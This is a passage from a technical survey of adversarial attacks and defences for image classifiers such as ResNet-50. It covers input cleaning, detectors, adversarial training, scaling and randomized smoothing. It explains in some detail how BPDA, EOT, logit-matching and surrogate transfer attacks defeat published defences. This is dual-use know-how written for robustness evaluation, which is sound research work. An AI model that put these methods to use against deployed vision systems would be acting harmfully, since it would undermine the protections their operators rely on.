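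No single strategy would have beaten all 13 defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. That conclusion was reasonable in 2020, when no AI system could read a defence's code and write an attack for it, but it may no longer hold.

### Cleaning the image before ResNet-50

The best-known defence of this kind for ResNet-50 tries to wash the perturbation out of the picture before the network receives it. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, tested five ways of doing so:

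- **Cropping and rescaling.** Take 30 random crops of 90 × 90 pixels, enlarge each to full size, and average the predictions.
- **Bit-depth reduction.** Store each colour value in 3 bits, which leaves eight possible levels.
- **JPEG compression** at quality 75.
- **Total variation minimisation.** Keep a random half of the pixels and compute the smoothest picture consistent with them.
- **Quilting.** Rebuild the picture from 5 × 5 patches, each chosen from a million patches of clean photographs for its similarity to the original.

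They measured a perturbation by dividing its L2 norm by that of the image, and most of their results are for a value of 0.06. If the image's root-mean-square pixel value is half of full brightness, a pixel typically changes by about 8 levels on the 0 to 255 scale. They used the FGSM, iterative FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner attacks.

An ordinary ResNet-50 (76% clean accuracy) correctly classified 40% to 60% of attacked images when its predictions were averaged over crops at test time, and 30% to 40% when the images were cleaned at test time by total variation minimisation or quilting. Retraining the network on cleaned images greatly improved accuracy on attacked images. A ResNet-50 trained on quilted images had 70.1% clean accuracy and 64% to 66% accuracy on adversarial images made for the ordinary ResNet-50.

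The attacker did not know about the cleaning in any of these tests. Guo and colleagues call one set of results "white-box", but even there the attacker had only the retrained network's weights and ignored the transformation applied to images before they reached the network. They believed that an attacker who knew about the transformation would still struggle, because their two preferred methods, total variation minimisation and quilting, are random and hard to differentiate.

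Athalye and colleagues showed that neither property is much of an obstacle. If g is the cleaning step and f the network, the attacker needs the gradient of f(g(x)). A good cleaning step leaves the picture looking almost the same, so g(x) ≈ x and its derivative is roughly that of doing nothing. The attacker therefore runs the real cleaning step in the forward pass and skips it in the backward pass:

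∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at the cleaned image g(x)

This is the simplest case of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). It also defeats the rounding defence in the three-input example, because skipping the rounding in the backward pass restores the gradient signs that FGSM uses.

Against randomised defences, attackers use expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random draws to find a perturbation that works on most of them. Attackers needed only EOT to break cropping, and only backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to break JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction. They needed both to break total variation minimisation and quilting.

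| Test | What the attacker knew | Relative size of change | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 retrained on quilted images | Weights of the ordinary ResNet-50 | 0.06 | 64–66% |
| ResNet-50 retrained on cropped, smoothed or quilted images | Weights of the retrained network | 0.06 | 31–50% |
| Inception-v3 with the strongest cleaning step | Weights and cleaning method, but not the random draws | 0.01 | 0% |

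The last row is Athalye and colleagues' result, and it wipes out the whole gain. Their attack also had a harder job, since it had to produce a randomly chosen target class with a perturbation one sixth as large. (The text of their paper gives the root-mean-square change as 0.05 and its table as 0.005. The table must be right, because 1% of a typical pixel value of 0.5 is 0.005, or just over one brightness level.)

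Athalye and colleagues used a different network from the original paper, but they first reproduced the defence's original results on Inception-v3, so the change of network probably doesn't explain the collapse. A more reasonable objection is that they describe using a standard network, whereas the original paper's best figures came from retrained ones. But an attacker can still use the same two approximations against a retrained network, and there is no obvious reason why retraining would have prevented the collapse.

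Both sets of numbers can be correct, because they were measured against attackers with different knowledge. Cleaning disrupts perturbations made by someone unaware of it, but offers no protection once the attacker learns of it. Athalye and colleagues add that quilting may be stronger if the attacker lacks full information about the exact process.

A similar defence enlarged each image by a random amount and padded it with zeros. Its designers had called an attack over many random patterns "computationally impossible". EOT lowered the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and one in part. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training.

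None of these cleaning steps is designed to remove a visible overlay. Smoothing and compression remove fine variation but keep large flat shapes with sharp edges, which make up almost all of a grid of coloured polygons.

### The multi-resolution self-ensemble

In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere". It stacks several copies of an image at different resolutions, with random noise added to each, and feeds them to a ResNet-152. Small classifiers attached to many of the network's layers then vote on the label.

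The voting rule, CrossMax, is meant to keep any one layer from deciding the outcome. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers, and takes the third-highest resulting value for each class.

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) lists the defence's claimed robust accuracy without adversarial training as 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes), at a budget of 8/255. When an attacker optimised a blank image for "cat" without any limit, the result had recognisable cat-like features. Truly robust networks often behave this way, so this seemed to be evidence against gradient masking.

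The first critical evaluation, written by four of the current version's seven authors, wrongly put the robust accuracy near zero. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round allowed a change of 8/255 from the previous round's output instead of from the original picture. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) measured perturbations of about 16, 24 and 31 brightness levels after the second, third and fourth rounds. By the twentieth round, they could reach 160. Two of the evaluation's authors acknowledged the mistake when Fort reported it in December 2024.

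The corrected version enforces the budget and adds a separate group's results. Its authors trained the defence themselves from the released code and attacked 100 test images from each dataset.

| Attack, each row adding to the one above from PGD on | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Perturbations made with CrossMax replaced by a plain average | 32.6% | 22.2% |
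| Averaging gradients over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Using the better of two attacks on each image lowers the figures slightly, to 10.9% and 13.6%. In the third row from the bottom, an attack on a simplified copy of the defence worked better than a direct attack on the defence itself. CrossMax had therefore made adversarial examples harder to find without removing them, and the cat-like gradients were a misleading sign of robustness.

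In a note replying to the faulty first version of the evaluation, Fort maintains that the defence keeps meaningful robustness. The note gives a preliminary figure of over 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger ensemble that uses 54 layers. This does not conflict with the corrected evaluation, which tested a different network. The 13.6% figure also has a sampling error of about seven points either way, because it comes from only 100 images. But both results are far below 48%, and both are upper bounds that a better attack could lower.

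Fort was right about the error, but the original claim was much too high, as the critics said. The corrected accuracy of 10.9% on CIFAR-10 is well above what an undefended network would keep, and about a quarter of the 44% that standard adversarial training achieved under AutoAttack.

Fort also questions whether every successful attack should count against the defence. He showed a lecture audience two attacked images, a house that the network called a road and a sea that it called a mountain, with a short list of possible answers. Most of the audience agreed with the network. If a perturbation changes what people see, the original label is no longer clearly right, as with blends. But two chosen images can't show how common this is, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their perturbations had any recognisable meaning.

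The episode also shows that attacks need checking as much as defences do. Zhang and colleagues now save the finished adversarial images to disk and use a separate script to test them against the original defence and data. Such a check would have exposed the oversized perturbations immediately.

### Detectors and add-on modules

A detector is meant to reject adversarial images rather than label them correctly. An evaluation needs to report both the share of adversarial images it rejects and the share of ordinary images it rejects by mistake, because a detector that rejected every image would catch every attack.

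One detector that Tramèr and colleagues tested adds random noise to the image and measures how much the logits shift. It relies on adversarial images being either unusually sensitive to noise or classified with unusually high confidence. Its designers claimed that it caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. But those properties are specific to particular attacks. PGD drives confidence up, while Carlini–Wagner stops just past the decision boundary, where a little noise can reverse the misclassification.

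Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an ordinary image of another class and perturbed the attacked image until its logits matched:

minimise ‖z(x′) − z(ordinary image)‖₂²

This attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the adversarial images, or 10% in a version with ten kinds of noise. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none of them, though it rejected some ordinary images by mistake.

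Recent work doesn't always meet this standard. In *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception*, Sharawy, Nakshbandi and Grigorescu (2026) build a detector from ResNet-18 or ResNet-50 by freezing the pretrained layers and training a new output layer. They report attack results only for FGSM, and these results measure how much the attack degrades a segmentation network (one that labels every pixel), not how often the detector detects the attack. They give no false-positive rate and test no adaptive attack, although they acknowledge that such attacks bypass many detectors.

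The validation accuracies the paper lists for the first ten epochs are all 0.3, 0.7 or 1.0, which is what a set of three images would produce. The paper also concludes that ResNet-50 does better than ResNet-18 on every measure, but in those epochs ResNet-50 never exceeds 0.7 and ResNet-18 reaches 1.0 three times. There is no reason yet to think the detector works, even against an attacker who is unaware of it.

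Add-on modules that steady a network's output raise a different problem, because their designers may not be claiming adversarial robustness at all. Dutson, Labiosa and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Video Models*, attach small "stabilisers" to frozen image networks so that their output flickers less on video. In the simplest version, each feature z becomes a running average over frames:

stabilised zₜ = β · zₜ + (1 − β) · stabilised zₜ₋₁

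More advanced versions use a small network to choose β for each feature. Dutson and colleagues target natural disturbances such as noise, rain and snow. They state that they do not target worst-case perturbations, and their tasks do not include image classification.

The formula suggests that such a module could help mainly against brief attacks. With β = 0.25, a one-frame change moves the stabilised feature by only a quarter of the change's size. If the attacker repeats the change in every frame, the effect grows to 44%, 58% and 68% over the next three frames and approaches 100%. The effect of a watermark or grid that stays in place would grow in the same way, and a single photograph has no earlier frames to average with. The module is also differentiable, so an attacker could run PGD through it without BPDA.

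## Adversarial training

At each step of adversarial training, the software perturbs the images to raise the network's current loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those perturbed images. The method does not depend on hiding gradients, and it has remained far more effective against stronger attacks than the defences in the previous section. On ImageNet, it has raised ResNet-50's accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 from 0% to about 39%. It requires several times as much computation as standard training and lowers accuracy on clean images by roughly 8 to 13 percentage points.

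### The objective and one training step

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the training images. In 2017, Aleksander Madry and colleagues replaced each image's loss with the highest loss an attacker could cause within the budget. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, write this min–max objective as

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

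PGD approximates the inner maximum, and one training step goes as follows.

1. **Attack the batch.** Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on every image.
2. **Compute the loss.** Feed the perturbed images to the network and compare its outputs with the original labels.
3. **Update the weights.** Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, take a step downhill and discard the perturbed images.

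The attack has to start again at every training step because a perturbation that raised the loss under the old weights may not raise it under the new ones. The weight update treats the perturbation δ as a constant, although δ depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this if δ is the allowed perturbation that maximises the loss, so a weak attack in training gives a misleading gradient as well as easy examples.

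In the earlier three-input example, FGSM changed the dog image so that the classifier labels it "cat". Suppose one classifier takes a training step on this perturbed image and another takes one on the clean image, both with a learning rate of 1.

| Image used in the step | New weights | Score, clean image | Score, perturbed image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | (2, −3, 1) | 0.35 | −0.20 |
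| Clean | (2.25, −2.88, 1.02) | 0.54 | −0.03 |
| Perturbed | (2.27, −2.78, 1) | 0.58 | 0.03 |

Both steps help, but only the adversarial step helps enough to correct the label of the perturbed image. The signs of the weights have not changed, so this image is still the worst one within the budget, and the classifier is now robust to all perturbations of the original image within that budget.

### What the extra passes cost

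An ordinary training step needs one forward and one backward pass per batch. Three-step PGD adds three of each, for a total of four of each. Compute rises less than fourfold because the attack's backward passes can skip the gradients for the weights. If a forward pass, the pixel gradients and the weight gradients each take one unit of compute, an ordinary step takes 3 units and an adversarial step takes 3 × 2 + 3 = 9, or three times as much.

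By the same count, ten attack steps would multiply the training compute by 7.7. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate a factor of nine. The difference probably arises because their TRADES loss also requires processing the clean images.

The computation this requires limited early work on ImageNet to one-step attacks. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, found that one-step training made networks robust to one-step attacks. Some of these networks did better on perturbed images than on clean ones, an effect called label leaking. A one-step attack computes its pattern from the true label in a simple, predictable way, so the network can learn to infer the label from the pattern. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) describes the first PGD training on ImageNet,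 for an Inception-v3 network, which took 53 machines in parallel.

Awad and colleagues use a less compute-intensive method called "free" adversarial training. One backward pass can compute the gradients for both the pixels and the weights. The software runs each batch K times in a row and uses these gradients to update the perturbation and the weights together after every pass. Cutting the number of epochs by a factor of K keeps the total computation about the same as in ordinary training.

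### Fast training and its sudden collapse

"Fast" adversarial training returns to one-step attacks but gives each a random start. It needs two forward and two backward passes per batch and often works about as well as multi-step training. However, it can suffer catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD falls to nearly zero within a single epoch while accuracy under FGSM stays high.

One-step training mostly checks the network at the far end of a large step, so the network can in effect learn gradient masking, bending its loss so that the step jumps over the harmful images. Along the attack direction, the score for "dog" might be 0.3 at the clean image, −0.2 halfway and 0.3 again at the full budget. FGSM lands on the last value and fails, but PGD's smaller steps find the negative score in the middle.

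Running a few PGD steps on held-out images after every epoch would reveal the collapse, and the trainer could then go back to the last weights saved before it. Researchers are still studying the problem. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026), for example, reports each method's results at its best and last epochs to check whether training stayed stable.

Multi-step training has a slower failure called robust overfitting. Robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising, but on test images it peaks and then declines, often while clean test accuracy is still improving. This fits Schmidt and colleagues' finding that robustness can require far more examples than ordinary accuracy. The simplest remedy is to stop training at the peak, but using the test images to find the peak slightly inflates the accuracy reported on them.

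### TRADES

The min–max objective never looks at the clean image. Hongyang Zhang and colleagues (2019) started from a different way of counting errors. A network fails on an image under attack either because it mislabels the clean image already or because the image is correctly labelled but lies within ε of a decision boundary. In the invented test of 100 images used earlier to define robust accuracy, 24 failures were of the first kind and 57 were of the second. Their loss, TRADES, has a term for each:

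TRADES = L(f(x), y) + β · max KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ)) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the clean image. The second measures how far an attacker can move the network's probabilities away from those it gives the clean image, whether or not these are right. If p are the clean probabilities and q the perturbed ones, then

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(k) ln( p(k) / q(k) )

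which is zero when the two are identical. In the earlier dog, wolf and cat example, the perturbation changed the probabilities from 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 to 0.46, 0.51 and 0.03. The first term is 0.14 and the KL divergence is 0.36. With β = 5, the value Bartoldson and colleagues use, the total is 1.96, most of it from the second term.

The weight β sets the balance between accuracy on clean images and robustness. When β is zero, TRADES is ordinary training. When β is very high, the loss is lowest if the network gives every image nearly the same probabilities, which no attacker can change but which are useless for classification. TRADES remains a standard baseline. *MLS-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI systems can improve machine-learning methods, includes it among the training procedures the systems should try to beat.

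### Robust accuracy on ImageNet

The best ResNet-50 results come from Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PartImageNet++ Dataset*. They ran AutoAttack on the publicly available adversarially trained ResNet-50s and on their own, using 10,000 validation images, ten from each class. They avoided RobustBench's 5,000 images because those include none from three of the classes. The oldest network in the table below is by Hadi Salman and colleagues, and another is by Yutong Bai and colleagues.

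The figures for larger networks come from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026). They are based on only 1,000 images, so each has a margin of error of about three percentage points. All the attacks use a perturbation budget of 4/255.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Salman and colleagues | 25.6 | 63.9% | 35.9% |
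| ResNet-50 with GELU, Bai and colleagues | 25.6 | 67.8% | 36.6% |
| ResNet-50 with GELU, Li and colleagues | 25.6 | 67.1% | 38.1% |
| The same, trained with part labels | 25.6 | 67.8% | 39.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 196.5 | 79.7% | 62.3% |

GELU is a smooth replacement for the ReLU. Li and colleagues reached 38.1% with plain PGD training by using GELU and a better training recipe. They left out TRADES because the evidence for it comes mainly from smaller datasets. Their attack takes two steps, so each batch needs three forward and three backward passes.

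The last percentage point of robust accuracy came from training the network to recognise parts of objects. Annotators outlined parts, such as an animal's head and body, in 100,000 training images, and a segmentation network labelled the parts in the rest. During training, small extra layers predicted these parts from ResNet-50's intermediate features. The researchers removed these layers afterwards. The gain is small for roughly 8,000 hours of annotation. It is also about the size of the sampling error in a single accuracy figure, although testing both networks on the same images makes the comparison somewhat more reliable. Using only the hand-drawn outlines lowered robust accuracy to 33.0%.

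Size appears to matter far more than any of these refinements, but the networks in the table also differ in training, so the effect of size can't be isolated. ResNet-101 had a shorter training schedule than the three networks below it in the table, which trained for 300 epochs with three-step PGD and stronger image augmentation. With 1.28 million images, 300 epochs of this training take about 1.5 billion forward passes and as many backward passes. Design details also matter, such as the convolutional stem tested in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*.

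RobustBench's leading ImageNet entry is a modified Swin-L with 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy, according to *VanillaBench*. Other groups have published higher figures. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports beating the previous record by 11.4 points with a very large vision transformer trained on web-scale image data. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* reaches 71.54% under AutoAttack by enlarging the network and adding generated images. It also describes oscillations in the training loss that led to overfitting, which the extra data alone did not prevent.

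### Must robustness cost accuracy?

Li and colleagues' best ResNet-50 is about 8 percentage points less accurate on clean images than PyTorch's older weights and about 13 points less accurate than the newer ones. The second comparison may be fairer, since their network was also trained with a modern recipe. *VanillaBench* finds that 30 robust ImageNet networks are on average 8.5 points less accurate on clean images than undefended networks of the same architecture. It probably understates the difference, because its undefended ImageNet baselines include PyTorch's older weights.

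The size of the perturbation budget used in training also affects accuracy. In *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019), training at 16/255 lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy by 25 points. Adapting the budget to each image recovered more than 10 of those points but lowered accuracy under attacks at the full 16/255 by 13 points.

Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is inherent, using an artificial task with two classes, labeled 1 and −1. One strong feature, also 1 or −1, matches the label 95% of the time. Many weak features each equal a small multiple of the label plus a lot of noise. If there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 1, their average has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

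An attacker who is allowed to change each feature by 0.06 can move that average to −0.03, which makes the same classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. The attack hardly changes the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack. This robust classifier is almost five points less accurate on clean data than the first, and more data would not close the gap because the task has no other robust features.

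The argument depends on whether photographs are like this, and human performance suggests that they contain much more robust evidence. A practical version of the argument remains plausible, in which a network of limited size, trained on limited data, has trouble finding that evidence and does better on clean images if it can also use the weak patterns.

Between 2019 and 2024, the gap in clean accuracy between the average robust ImageNet network and the best undefended one shrank from 25 points to under 14. *VanillaBench* reports that average clean accuracy was 62.6% for robust networks published in 2019 and 77.4% for those published in 2024, while the best undefended accuracy rose from 87.5% to 91.0%. In the table above, robust and clean accuracy mostly rise together, and two of the robust networks label clean photographs more accurately than an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 with the older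 weights. But undefended networks also improve with scale, and no robust network in *VanillaBench* matches the best of them.

### How far can scale go?

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict where this progress would end on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images and fitted a formula to the resulting loss. For perfectly realistic images it is

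loss = A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and A, B, a, b and E are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E doesn't. Less realistic images raise both E and B.

The formula implied that the previous record-holding network, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. With the same training compute, a network with 79 million parameters and more data reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, about one percentage point above the previous record. The largest run used 500 million training samples and reached 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images.

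The long-range forecast is much less certain. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that accuracy will level off near 90% and that approaching this level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. Their own record run used a little over 10²¹ operations. The forecast extends a curve fitted to existing networks by a factor of nearly a billion, so it can't establish a ceiling, but it is strong evidence that adding compute to current methods won't solve the problem soon.

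They then checked whether the attacks had made some of the misclassified images invalid, meaning that the original label no longer fitted. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong, and judged 727 invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. If people labelled all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

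That match is less striking than it looks, partly because roughly three to four of the 9.5 points of human error were there before any attack. People correctly labelled about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images. Bartoldson and colleagues report that this was 25% lower than on the clean versions, without it being clear whether they mean percentage points or a relative drop. People must therefore have mislabelled 11% to 15% of the clean versions too, which is not surprising for 32 × 32 pixel images. The labellers were also members of the research team, and nobody checked the 7,371 images the network had got right.

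The last omission also affects the corrected score. Removing the 727 invalid images raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, but accuracy could only rise because the network had misclassified every image removed. A fair correction would apply the same test to the images it classified correctly. Still, the central observation that some successful attacks at 8/255 change what very small pictures show seems right.

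The record has changed little since. *VanillaBench* lists a top CIFAR-10 result of 75.28%, from a network with the same architecture but a further robustness step applied after training. Bartoldson and colleagues do not determine how many attacked ImageNet images are invalid. The share is probably lower than for CIFAR-10, because the perturbation budget of 4/255 is half as large and the images are much more detailed.

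### Other norms and larger budgets

Training at L-infinity 4/255 gives limited protection against perturbations outside that limit. Li and colleagues tested the same ResNet-50s at 8/255 and under two other norms. One was L1, where the budget limits the sum of the absolute changes to pixel values.

| ResNet-50 | L-infinity 4/255 | L-infinity 8/255 | L2, budget 2 | L1, budget 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
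| Salman and colleagues | 35.9% | 13.2% | 13.7% | 2.0% |
| Bai and colleagues | 36.6% | 10.8% | 16.8% | 3.0% |
| Li and colleagues | 38.1% | 12.6% | 21.6% | 5.0% |
| The same, with part labels | 39.1% | 13.6% | 24.3% | 6.2% |

An L1 budget of 75 is enough to turn 25 black pixels fully white. Training with changes of at most four levels per value does not include such concentrated changes. Gains at one budget also do not always carry over to another. Bai and colleagues' network is more robust than Salman and colleagues' at 4/255 but less robust at 8/255.

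*Auto-ART* (2026) cites a benchmark of 16 models and nine attack types, each at 20 strengths, in which worst-case accuracy was below random guessing. Worst-case accuracy is a harsh standard because a network has to withstand every type of attack, but a real attacker can choose whichever type works.

Adversarial training is also limited against everyday image damage. *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* (Shah and Raj, 2023) compared it with a method that blurs and fades each picture away from a chosen point, much as human vision does. Adversarial training protected better against attacks, but the blurring method was up to 7 points more accurate on average under common corruptions. The adversarially trained networks used the fast method with a budget of only about 2/255, so stronger training might have changed the comparison.

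### Robust networks and human categories

Some evidence suggested that robust networks might see more as people do. Li and colleagues measured how closely a network's mistakes on distorted pictures match people's, beyond what chance would produce. Adversarial training raised this score from 0.195 to 0.252, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Similarly, Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations made with robust networks can sway people.

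Reznik and colleagues tested this hope with pictures on which robust networks disagree. They searched the inputs of an image generator for pictures that one of the four larger networks in the ImageNet table confidently placed in one class and another network in a different class, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two classes for pictures from a set of 1,008.

Each network agreed with people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on pictures designed to make it disagree with another network. The majority vote of other participants predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time. Even when all ten people who saw a picture agreed, the networks did no better than chance.

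The design guarantees that the four networks agree with people 50% of the time on average, whatever the networks have learned. Each picture is made so that two networks give opposite answers, and a person must choose one of those answers, so the two networks' rates of agreement with people add up to 100%. However, none of the four agreed with people clearly more often than the others, which is informative because a network with human-like categories would have done so.

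Reznik and colleagues avoided this problem in a second test by showing the same pictures to 17 other robust networks that had not been used to make them. These networks agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher accuracy under PGD did not agree with people significantly more often. The comparison covers only robust networks, so it doesn't contradict the evidence that adversarial training brings a network somewhat closer to people than ordinary training does. The training objective controls a network's answers only within 4/255 of a training photograph, and these generated pictures lie well outside that range.

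### Robust networks as surrogates

An attacker can also use a robust network to make perturbations for attacking other networks. Awad and colleagues trained 36 architectures with the free method and compared them with ordinarily trained versions. In the main test, they made perturbations with a budget of 16/255 on four small networks of each kind and applied them to eight larger networks of each kind. The table gives the larger networks' average accuracy on 2,000 images. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

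| Surrogate | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Attacks crafted on a robust surrogate instead of an ordinary one lower the accuracy of robust targets by a further 35 points, but lower the accuracy of ordinary targets by only 6 more. Awad and colleagues warn that widespread adversarial training could make everyone's networks easier to attack. At this perturbation budget, which is four times the usual one, that concern applies mainly to other robust networks.

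The surrogate's level of robustness also matters. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, made targeted perturbations on ResNet-50s trained with different L2 budgets, again allowing changes of up to 16/255. The table shows how often the target network gave the label the attacker chose.

| Target | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Trained at L2 0.1 | Trained at L2 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
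| VGG16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| Inception-v3 | 43.6% | 73.1% | 55.0% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

An L2 budget of 0.1, spread evenly over the image, is about a fifteenth of a brightness level per value. Training a surrogate with this budget gives it almost no protection, but nearly doubles the success rate of its attacks on VGG16. As the surrogate becomes more robust, its attacks get weaker against ordinary convolutional networks but keep getting stronger against adversarially trained ones. Springer and colleagues suggest that a slightly robust network uses patterns that many networks share, while a very robust one doesn't use the fragile patterns that ordinary networks still depend on. If so, the best surrogate depends on how the target was trained. An attacker who doesn't know that can try several, since Salman and colleagues have published robust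 ResNet-50 weights for a range of budgets.

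## Randomized smoothing and purification

AutoAttack shows that the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 resists all perturbations of 4/255 on at most 39% of images, but it can't prove that the network resists them on any particular image. Randomized smoothing can provide such a proof by classifying thousands of noisy copies of an image, taking the majority label, and calculating an L2 distance within which no perturbation can change that label. On ImageNet these distances are too short to cover a change of 4/255 in every pixel value, let alone a visible overlay. Diffusion purification adds noise to an image and then removes it, but it offers no proof, and stronger attacks have lowered its measured accuracy.

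### The vote and its radius

Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues used smoothing to produce the first certified ImageNet classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then proved a larger radius for the same kind of vote. They start with any classifier f, such as ResNet-50, and define a smoothed classifier g:

g(x) = the class that f is most likely to return for x + e

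Here e is random noise, drawn independently for each pixel value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. A σ of 0.5 is half the full brightness range, or about 127 levels. A hummingbird in a 224 × 224 picture is still easy to recognise under this much noise.

Suppose f returns class A for at least a share p of the noisy copies, and any other class for at most a share q. The theorem guarantees that g returns A for every image x + δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

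R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, because 99% of normal draws fall below 2.33 standard deviations. In practice, Cohen and colleagues set q to 1 − p, which simplifies the formula to

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. R falls to 0.64 at p = 0.9 and to zero at p = 0.5.

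### Why the theorem holds

The noisy copies of x form a cloud centred on x, and those of x + δ form a cloud of the same shape centred a distance ‖δ‖₂ away. The only known fact about f is that it returns A on a share p of the first cloud. The proof finds the f that meets this condition but returns A as rarely as possible on the second cloud.

This worst-case f should return A where the first cloud is dense compared with the second. The ratio of the two densities depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, so the best place for the boundary is a flat surface at right angles to δ. To contain a share p of the first cloud, the surface must be σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. On the second cloud, the share of A is then

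Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

and A keeps its majority as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5, p = 0.99 and a perturbation of length 1, the share of A could fall from 99% to 63%, but no further.

The three-input dog and cat classifier used earlier has a flat boundary, which is the worst case the formula assumes. With σ = 0.1, the classifier labels 82.5% of noisy copies of the dog image "dog", and the formula gives a radius of 0.094, exactly the distance to the boundary that DeepFool found. When the boundary is curved, the certified radius can be much too small. Cohen and colleagues construct an example in which g gives the same label everywhere but the certified radius can be arbitrarily close to zero.

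The proof makes no assumption about f's architecture or gradients, so gradient masking can't inflate the radius and a stronger attack can't reduce it.

### Sampling and abstention

Nobody can compute p exactly for a network like ResNet-50, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. **Guess the class.** Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common label.
2. **Count the votes.** Classify 100,000 new copies and count how many receive that label. Reusing the first 100 would favour a label that had been lucky.
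3. **Allow for chance.** Calculate a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. **Certify or abstain.** If the bound is above 0.5, return the label and the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies receive the label "dog", the lower bound is about 0.989 and the radius is 1.15 instead of 1.16. For any one image, the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius within which g's label can change.

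This failure rate can often be lowered with few extra noisy copies. In the example above, cutting it from one in a thousand to one in a million with the same number of copies would reduce the radius only from 1.15 to 1.14. *LipNeXt* (2026), which scales up networks with a built-in limit on how fast their output can change, argues instead that even the original rate is too high for security-critical uses and that lowering it takes many more copies. Its stronger objection is that smoothing needs thousands of passes through the network for every image, whereas the guarantees in *LipNeXt* need no sampling.

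The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 receive the same label, the lower bound on p is 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ.

Predicting a label without a certificate requires far fewer copies. On the hardware Cohen and colleagues used, 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, compared with 110 seconds for a certificate. At σ = 0.25, the program abstained on 12% of ImageNet images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can cause abstentions with a perturbation slightly shorter than R, which can bring the vote so close to a tie that the program abstains even though g's label has not changed.

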